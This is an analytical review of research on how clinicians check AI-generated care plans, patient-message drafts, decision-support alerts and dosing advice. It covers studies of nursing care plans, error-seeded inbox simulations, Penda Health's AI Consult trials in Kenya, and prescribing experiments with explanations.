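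The methods section doesn't say whether the experts had the case summaries in front of them when they scored the care plans, although it would be hard to judge individualisation without them. The researchers also excluded records with substantial gaps or contradictions they couldn't resolve, so the models worked from tidier information than a ward often has. The results give scores but don't list mistakes. In another part of the study, all 120 women who rated DeepSeek's answers to their own questions gave it exactly 3 out of 5 for both satisfaction and usefulness. People rarely agree that perfectly, so the study's precise figures deserve some caution.

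*The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process* compares ChatGPT's choices in three cases with the consensus of an expert panel. In the first case, ChatGPT chose the panel's nursing diagnosis and came close on the goals and interventions. In the second, it again chose the panel's diagnosis but a different goal and intervention. It did worst in the third, again mostly on goals and interventions. A nurse who stops checking once the diagnosis looks right would miss these differences. They may not all be errors, because the panel counted 60% agreement among its members as consensus.

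### A fault that no single plan shows

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, found a kind of bias that a nurse could not detect by checking one plan, however carefully. They wrote a vignette about a heart patient who became upset and insulted the nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and residence to make 96 profiles, and had GPT-4 write 100 care plans for each, 9,600 in all.

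Two cardiology nurses, each with more than 15 years' experience, scored 500 of the plans for safety, applicability and completeness. The average score was 4.47 out of 5, and agreement was high (kappa 0.76 to 0.81). A third expert settled any disagreement of two points or more. The nurses had no patient record to compare the plans with, because the patient was invented. All 500 plans also responded to essentially the same situation, which probably made it easier for the nurses to agree.

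Yet the content of the plans varied with the patient's income and age. Plans for low-income patients were about 10% less likely to suggest adjusting the patient's surroundings. Plans for older patients were about 33% more likely to cover pain management and 62% more likely to involve the family. Some of the differences by age may be defensible, since an older patient may need more help from relatives, but it is harder to think of a clinical reason for the difference by income.

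A nurse reading one low-income patient's plan sees nothing wrong with it. Many good plans don't mention the patient's surroundings, and she can't tell from one plan that a richer patient would have been more likely to get a suggestion about them. Finding the pattern took a statistical comparison of thousands of plans. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that a text is free of faults, because both raters can miss the same one.

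### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Many hospitals let patients message their clinicians through an online portal, and some now use language models to draft the replies. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply. Clinicians' use of the drafts varies a lot.

- *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York. Overall use was 19.4%, and it rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the instructions it gave the model.
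- A pilot with 162 clinicians, which MDedge reported, had an average of 20%. In gastroenterology and hepatology, nurses used 29% of drafts, and doctors and advanced practitioners 24%. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% and doctors 15%.
- *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages by 100 physicians at a hospital that doesn't work in English. They used the draft in 58% of replies, and in 43% of those they kept a large part of its text. That comes to about a quarter of all replies.

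*Artificial intelligence-generated draft replies to patient messages in pediatrics* reports that paediatric clinicians used the drafts less than obstetric clinicians did, but found that the drafts made the task feel lighter. Paediatric messages pose an added difficulty because the writer is often a parent. In a study by Tse and colleagues, which the systematic review of drafted replies also covers, GPT-4 correctly identified the writer in 76% of the messages written by a parent or other representative. In the other 24%, a clinician would have to notice who was asking before deciding what the reply could safely disclose.

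Nurses seem to like the drafts more than doctors do. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses like AI for MyChart messages* describes a trial with nearly 70 staff at UCHealth in Colorado. Registered nurses viewed the tool more favourably than physicians did, and were the most likely to say it helped them stay within their scope of practice and reduced the need to forward messages. A nurse may gain more from a draft that supplies an answer she would otherwise have to ask a doctor for, but such a draft is harder for her to check because she may not know the answer herself.

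How often clinicians use AI drafts doesn't measure how well they check them. A clinician may discard an accurate draft because it is too long, or because a phone call would be kinder. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the AI wrote 103 words about a patient's knee, elbow and test results, and the physician sent a 59-word reply. In another, the physician kept the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. Neither change by itself means the draft contained an error.

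*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of drafted replies. It reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. It also found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, comparing AI-generated replies with the real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

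### Drafts with planted errors

Researchers need to know where the mistakes in a draft are to test whether clinicians catch them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that met this requirement. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained false statements or omissions that could harm the patient. The researchers then examined the replies the doctors sent in the simulation.

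On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct each error adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited.

If that range applies to each of the four drafts, between seven and nine doctors sent each one unedited. At least 13 failed to fix the error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. So a hospital could be misled if it takes frequent edits as a sign that staff are checking drafts carefully.

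This result puts dc, the chance of turning a wrong recommendation into right care in the formula for error after checking, at about one-third. Suppose a live system makes a serious error in 5% of its drafts and doctors correct the same share of those errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 would contain a serious error and about 33 of those would reach patients. Any errors the doctors introduced into good drafts would add to that number.

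Nevertheless, the doctors thought well of the drafts. Ninety per cent agreed that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Four faulty drafts and 20 doctors are small samples, but at least 13 of the doctors missed each faulty draft, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually difficult draft. A more important limitation is that every message came with a draft, so the simulation can't show how many harmful omissions the same doctors would have made if they had written the replies themselves. It is evidence that doctors check drafts poorly, but not that the drafts make care worse. The simulation also didn't test nurses, who may do better or worse than doctors.

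Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, possibly because people who took part in a conversation remember what was said and notice wrong statements. If so, a nurse should be better at checking a note of her own assessment than a summary of someone else's.

### Time, the record and expecting errors

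The most obvious difference between scoring a text in a study and editing one at work is time, though study raters can be short of it too. At the hospital where physicians used 58% of drafts, they spent about two and a half minutes on a reply whether or not they started from a draft, which leaves little time to read through a chart. The two nurses in Bai and colleagues' study were unpaid volunteers who scored 500 plans each, which would have taken 25 hours at three minutes a plan.

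A working clinician usually has access to better information than a rater in a study, who has only what the researchers provide. She can open the full chart, including this morning's entries, and may know the patient. But a rater who is given the source note has been told to compare the summary with it, while the clinician has to decide for herself which sentences to look up, and a fluent draft gives her little reason to pick one over another.

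Raters also expect to find errors. A rubric with a safety item prompts them to check whether each text is safe, while a clinician with a full inbox is mostly deciding what to tell the patient. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If a live system makes fewer mistakes, clinicians could become complacent and miss even more than two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Knowing their own patients might offset this. A hospital could test this by adding a few drafts with known errors to a test inbox, with the usual workload and the chart available, and counting how many its nurses and doctors correct.

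## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: what clinicians did with the advice

Unlike the doctors in the inbox simulation, clinicians at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, have used a language model in consultations with real patients since February 2024. Researchers have compared clinicians with and without the tool, AI Consult, and physicians have judged both its advice and what clinicians did with it.

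Most AI Consult users are clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma who deliver much of Kenya's primary care. They diagnose and prescribe independently, often with no senior colleague to consult. Their responses to the tool are only indirect evidence of how nurses would respond.

### How AI Consult works

Unlike in the sepsis example, where the software gave its advice first and the nurse judged it, the clinical officer at Penda sees the patient and types her findings before the model checks them for mistakes. In the current version, the check runs whenever she moves from one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) to another. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to the model, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

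- Green is a tick, meaning the model found no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for serious concerns, which she has to acknowledge before she can continue.

In one case, a red alert led an officer to remove an antibiotic the patient did not need. The AI had checked her prescription, and she then had to decide whether its alert was right. She could have overridden the alert by acknowledging it and leaving the prescription unchanged. When an officer changes the record, the model runs again, and the colour usually turns yellow or green if the problem has gone.

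A red alert responds to a decision the officer has already typed, so the clinic has a record of her initial judgment, which a ward seldom has. But the model can use only what is in the record. If an officer notices that a child looks very ill and doesn't write it down, the model may flag a sensible decision. It can also do so when the reason is recorded. One officer complained that the tool marked injections red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down.

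### From a button to an automatic alert

The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when officers clicked a button and chose the kind they wanted, such as a long commentary on the case or a management plan. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,106 visits and collected the views of 42 staff, four of them nurses. Over eight months, use rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Staff found the early output too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a one-paragraph summary, which soon accounted for most requests.

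Officers mainly asked for help with difficult cases and tended not to ask when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but an officer who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommend looking for alternatives to tools that give advice only on request.

Staff rated about 31% of the model's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. But Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from the same version and found many in which officers hadn't acted on correct, usable advice. A thumbs-up evidently doesn't mean the officer followed the advice.

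Penda introduced the automatic version in January 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how testing and staff feedback shaped it. Penda first considered running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check earlier. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed how officers worked too drastically, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

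More problems emerged once officers were using the tool with patients. Responses slowed down when many officers used it at once, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics didn't have. Its staff read the comments and rewrote the software and the model's instructions, but they did not retrain the model.

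Even with these improvements, seeing the alerts initially made little difference to what officers did. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one part of the record was red. For comparison, it also ran the model silently for officers who didn't have the tool. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red.

In March 2025, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues coached officers at each clinic, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told officers their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also just made the tool faster and more reliable.

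The left-in-red rate measures agreement with the model rather than good judgement. An officer who gives in to a wrong alert improves her score as much as one who corrects a real mistake. If nearly all red alerts are correct, pressing officers to clear them probably helps patients on balance, but it also gives officers a reason not to override the wrong ones.

### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, but the two groups add up to 39,579, so the published total may be wrong. A panel of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI, including 29 from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits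 without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After active deployment began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The study also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error per 14 visits or so, which implies that the rate fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. For diagnosis, the equivalent fall is from about 35% to 29%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

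Two physicians rated about a quarter of the visits, and they agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Their disagreement makes the error rates uncertain, but it matters less for the comparison between the two groups.

A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only the written record, not the consultation itself. If an officer examined a child's ears but didn't write it down, a rater would assume she hadn't looked. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. The largest improvement, a 32% reduction in errors, was in history-taking and examination, where longer notes would improve the ratings most. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also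 assessed the officers' notes during the visits.

The colours were informative about treatment errors. The physicians found such errors in 68% of visits where the model's final response on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But an officer who took a green tick as approval would still have been wrong about a third of the time, at least by this panel's standards. The mistakes left in those visits are omission errors.

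Penda's safety reports contain no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but they include one death in each group that the model's alerts might have helped to prevent. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the model produced several red alerts that the officer could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model produced red alerts recommending oxygen. The officer may not have seen them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliable.

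Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

### Harmful advice in the 2024 records

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied the first version of AI Consult in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). They work mainly at the KEMRI-Wellcome research programme in Nairobi, the health organisation PATH, and Penda. They recruited 30 Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and compare the officer's original note, the advice and the final note. All the records came from visits in which the officer had asked for the long commentary, which made up a minority of requests.

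The doctors found actively harmful advice in 115 records, or 7.8%. They considered 37 of these major safety concerns and 78 minor ones. The final records suggested that officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. They didn't act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

The tool also had many chances to help, because 37% of the original notes contained a safety concern. The paper's abstract states that the risk was "fully mitigated" in 118 records, but according to its results section, the tool removed the risk in 67 of these and only reduced it in the other 51. In another 362 records, the tool gave helpful advice but the officer kept the risky plan. Across the whole sample, officers changed nothing in response to the tool in 917 records, or 62%.

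Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Officers could produce much the same pattern by doing nothing, so it doesn't necessarily mean they preferred harmful advice. Suppose an officer has prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and doesn't change the prescription after the model gives its advice. If the advice was to stop the antibiotic, she has ignored good advice. If the advice was to keep it, harmful advice appears in the final record. She might not have read the advice in either case.

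This seems to have happened often. The researchers reviewed the cases marked as major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's note. So some of the 67 cases may be officers' own mistakes that the model failed to catch, rather than mistakes caused by its advice.

Officers left out harmful advice in 48 of the 115 cases. If they had ignored it as often as they left records unchanged in general, they would have left it out in about 72. The comparison is rough, because an officer can change one part of a record and ignore the advice about another, but it gives no sign that officers recognised the advice as harmful.

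Some officers did catch mistakes. In one case the researchers describe, an officer overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the right diagnosis and referred the patient. To count such cases, researchers could look for records in which the officer dropped the harmful part of the advice but used the rest. They could also ask officers to give a reason whenever they reject any of the advice.

The rate of harmful advice depends on who is judging. Penda's audit of 100 cases from the same version found no unsafe output. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the auditors' standards, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand, so Penda's team was probably more lenient than the 30 doctors. The doctors also differed among themselves, and one of them raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

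### A trial measuring what happened to patients

Neither study could establish whether patients did better. To find out, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded it. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial.

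The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the automatic version, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of six family physicians judged the reported events.

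Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. These raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were slightly higher with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08.

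This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread differently across clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The table uses invented figures for two clinics. Patients at one of them are more likely to have a treatment failure, whoever sees them.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
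|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 93 of 3,000 (3.1%) |
| Lower-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 101 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic, but the tool looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients with the tool attended the higher-risk clinic. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. Differences between individual officers can distort the figures in the same way, and they don't average out as well among 103 officers as they would among thousands of patients. The uneven patient numbers fit this explanation, but confirming it would require failure rates for each clinic and officer.

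The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison and was the researchers' planned main analysis. But its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so it doesn't establish a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

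### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Readers can use a flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues to match the quality of the advice with the officer's response.

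| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

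Officers rejected good advice 206 times and accepted bad advice, at least in part, 25 times, so under-reliance was about eight times as common as over-reliance in this sample. That is mainly because the advice was bad in only 42 cases. Officers followed at least some of it in 25 of those (60%).

Officers showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They rejected 40% of the bad advice (17 of 42) and 22% of the good advice (206 of 918). The gap is probably not due to chance alone, though 42 cases is a small sample. The 2024 records showed no such pattern, perhaps because officers could leave the old commentary unread but had to acknowledge a red alert. Even so, officers were about as likely to follow bad advice in full (21%) as good advice (20%).

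According to the formula for error after checking, rejecting advice at these rates is better than always following red alerts only if fewer than about one in twelve rejections of good advice lead to worse care. The panel's judgments of the officers' decisions suggest that the true share was much higher. The panel considered only 18 of the 232 rejections justified, so at least 188 of the 206 rejections of good advice were unjustified in its view. However, following a single dangerous alert could do more harm than many unjustified rejections.

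Overall, the panel judged 28.4% of the officers' decisions to be justified, but this low figure depends heavily on how the panel treated partial compliance.

| Officer's response | Decisions the panel judged justified |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 180 of 195 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 86 of 573 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 18 of 232 (8%) |
| All responses | 284 of 1,000 (28%) |

In 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, clinicians followed part of the advice. Suppose an alert recommends repeating a child's temperature, testing for malaria and changing the antibiotic. An officer who does only the first two might have made a serious mistake, or might know that the clinic has run out of the suggested drug. Cost could also matter, since patients paid cash for more than four in ten visits in the 2025 study. A physician reading the record later may not be able to tell these situations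 apart.

The panel's view of a decision also seems to have depended largely on its view of the advice. It judged 180 of the fully followed cases justified, the same number in which it had rated the advice definitely or mostly safe. If the panel misjudged some advice because the record left something out, it would have faulted the officer for correctly rejecting it. The 28.4% is therefore best read as how often officers did what the panel would have done.

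These figures cover only red alerts, so they don't measure how often the model showed green when something was wrong, or how officers responded to yellow advice. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one might give bad advice less often, but that alone wouldn't lead officers to accept more of its good advice.

### Better records but similar outcomes

The trial's panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Notes written with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for completeness.

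The notes may have improved more than the care did. The software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the panel may sometimes have been grading the model's writing. An officer can add "return if the fever lasts more than two days" without saying it to the mother. The trial's more specific measures of prescribing didn't clearly improve. Among patients with a fever, for example, antibiotic use was correct for 42% of those whose officers had the tool and 46% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these groups were small, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.

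Agweyu and colleagues give several reasons why patients' outcomes didn't measurably change:

- Much of what happens to a patient depends on things other than the care given in the clinic.
- Failures were rare, and the trial was large enough only to detect a very big effect.
- Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement.
- Officers were free to ignore the tool, and those with and without it worked in the same buildings and could share ideas.
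- Two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that get better without much treatment. A clinician can misjudge a cold, for example, and the patient will still recover.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If the tool instead reduced failures by 12.7%, as it did treatment errors in the 2025 study, there would be only about 2.5 fewer failures per 1,000. By a rough calculation with the standard sample-size formula, detecting that difference would take well over 100,000 patients. The trial's result is therefore compatible both with a real improvement in treatment in the 2025 study and with mostly better documentation.

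Earlier experience with the tool may also have narrowed the gap. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network of clinics, so many officers probably took part in both. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this fall as learning. Any of those officers who then joined the trial's comparison group would have brought that learning into it.

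Treatment failure may also be a poor measure of whether an officer was right to take the advice. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. This was an after-the-fact analysis, but it points to a problem for the trial, which counted a return visit with unresolved symptoms as a failure. An officer who follows a red alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic may be more likely to have the patient return.

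## Explanations in prescribing experiments

AI Consult gave clinical officers a reason with each alert, but the Kenyan studies didn't test whether the reasons helped. Three prescribing experiments, on antidepressants, intensive-care drugs and insulin, compared advice with and without an explanation. Most of the participants were doctors, although nurses often make these decisions. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the bedside nurse adjust the doses to reach it.

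### What a feature-based explanation of a dose shows

Suppose a program recommends 9 units of insulin before lunch for a man with diabetes. His blood sugar was high after yesterday's lunch, and he weighs 110 kg. An explanation method runs the dosing model with and without each of these facts, replacing any it leaves out with typical values.

| Facts given to the model | Recommended dose |
|---|---|
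| Neither | 4 units |
| High blood sugar only | 6 units |
| High weight only | 5 units |
| Both | 9 units |

High blood sugar adds 2 units if the method includes it first (from 4 to 6) and 4 units if it comes second (from 5 to 9), for an average of 3. His weight adds 1 or 3 units, for an average of 2. Adding both averages to the starting dose of 4 units gives 9. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method in game theory for dividing winnings among players. The clinician sees "blood sugar +3, weight +2", often as coloured bars.

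The bars show what raised the model's recommendation from 4 units to 9, but not whether 9 is right. If the man feels sick and won't eat his lunch, 9 units could make his blood sugar dangerously low, and the bars would look the same. If a badly trained model recommended 19 units, its bars would also add up to 19.

### Why people want them

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that explanations matter most when a recommendation is far from what the clinician expected. She can then check whether the factors behind it make clinical sense. For example, people with failing kidneys clear insulin slowly and often need less of it. If the man has kidney disease and the explanation doesn't mention his kidneys, the clinician has a specific reason to doubt the 9 units, whereas without the explanation she would know only that she disagreed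 with the program.

Amann and colleagues expect this to work mainly for systematic errors, such as a model's mistakes about patients who were rare in its training data. Random errors, such as ones caused by noise in the data, are harder to spot. They also argue that clinicians can report failures to the developers, so an explanation could help later patients too.

Nurses make similar arguments. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study that included nurses and doctors, some participants wanted explanations to prompt safety checks or challenge their own view. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did.

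Clinicians usually see only the top few factors, which makes a missing factor hard to interpret. If kidney function isn't on the list, the model may not have used it at all, or may have used it with only a slight effect on the dose. The clinician would be right to worry in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

### Influence and accuracy

An explanation can change how far a clinician moves towards the AI's dose without making her final dose any better. Festor and colleagues measure influence as

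influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose).

The AI's influence is 0 if the clinician ignores it and 1 if she adopts its dose. Suppose the right dose is 6 units and her first answer is 8. If the AI recommends 5 and she moves to 6.5, its influence is 0.5 and her error falls from 2 units to 0.5. If the AI recommends 14 and she moves to 11, its influence is again 0.5, but her error rises from 2 units to 5.

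Researchers need a reference standard to measure accuracy but not to measure influence, which makes influence attractive to those studying treatments on which experts disagree. However, a more persuasive explanation is an improvement only if it persuades people of the right things. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with Shapley-based factor weights. This finding is about influence, and the extra acceptance would be a problem if it extended to wrong advice.

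### Choosing an antidepressant

The earliest of the three experiments, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), measured accuracy. Its participants were 220 American clinicians recruited online, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each chose antidepressants in 17 written scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios had no recommendation, eight had a correct one and four had an incorrect one.

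The researchers made up the recommendations instead of taking them from a real model. For each patient, five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choices. Correct advice put a top-rated drug first, and incorrect advice put a bottom-rated one first. In one incorrect case, the system recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines make it a less-preferred option for such patients.

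Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had one of three kinds:

- a placebo, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four parts of the patient's history
- prescribing rules written by specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep

Without advice, the clinicians scored an average of 0.357. The table shows their scores with advice.

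| Explanation | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Explanations made no significant difference when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, scores were lowest with the feature-based explanation, the only kind for which Jacobs and colleagues report a significant drop from 0.357.

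The experiment doesn't establish that feature-based explanations made bad advice more harmful. The fair comparison is with the same bad advice and no explanation, where the score was 0.298. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the effect of adding the feature-based explanation between a loss of 0.10 and a gain of 0.03, a range that includes no effect. The explanation is unlikely to have fully offset the harm from the bad advice, since getting back to 0.357 would have taken a gain of about 0.06.

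The same calculation for prescribing rules gives a range from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.10, so the rules may have undone all of the harm or none of it. Rules seem more promising than a list of factors for catching a mistake like the venlafaxine one, because they can include reasons not to use a drug, while a list of factors shows only what went into the recommendation.

The clinicians also made little use of good advice. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone, but clinicians with its advice averaged 0.356, almost the same as without it. Part of the gap may reflect genuine disagreement about antidepressants, since the specialists who set the reference standard all came from the north-eastern United States. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable the system was.

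### Fluids and blood-pressure drugs in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied a treatment for which no accepted right answer exists. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to set hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor completed 16 trials, of which the first four were practice, and worked under four conditions:

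- the patient's data alone
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and an AI's recommended doses
- the data, the AI's doses and an explanation

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the doses. The AI's advice shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one, both significant changes. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted it by 70, which was not significant. For the vasopressor, the AI's advice shifted the dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Adding an explanation therefore had no detectable effect on the doses.

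The kind of explanation may be partly responsible. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so it showed why the patient belonged in the group, but not why that group should receive those doses. Such a list would also tend to omit anything unusual about the patient, so it was poorly suited to revealing a neglected fact that might make the group's dose wrong for him.

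Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons. The advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, or the doctors, seeing one case after another, may have decided early whether to use the explanations. Some doctors commented that the listed factors didn't seem physiologically plausible. The doctors took an average of 83 seconds per case with an explanation and 79 without one, a difference that isn't significant and leaves little time to study the explanation.

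Explanations could still be useful despite this result, because they could help doctors tell good doses from bad without changing the AI's average influence. Suppose half of the AI's doses are good and half are bad, and that without explanations doctors move 90 ml an hour towards all of them. With explanations, they move 120 towards the good doses and 60 towards the bad ones. The average is still 90, although the doctors now follow good advice more and bad advice less. Without a reference standard, the researchers could not have separated the good doses from the bad.

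### Insulin doses for hospital patients

The newest experiment does have reference doses. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) introduces an explanation method for a model that recommends insulin to hospital patients in Shanghai. The method shows how facts about a patient affect the recommendation, both singly and in combination. In the invented lunch example, it would show +2 for blood sugar, +1 for weight and +2 for having both.

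Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on the method. In a later evaluation, experts judged the factor, its direction and its size all correct for 74.3% of the listed items, up from 52.5% before the constraints. But an explanation can agree with doctors without being true of the model. One patient's blood sugar after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L after his pre-lunch insulin was cut from 6 units to 3. The first version of the explanation showed this combination lowering the next dose, which is medically backwards, and the constrained version showed it raising the dose.

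The constraints changed the explanation but not the dosing model. This was an improvement if the first explanation was wrong about the model. But if the model really had used those facts backwards, the constraint hid a useful warning. Another constraint stops explanations from putting much weight on missing records, although a doctor would surely want to know if a dose depended on them.

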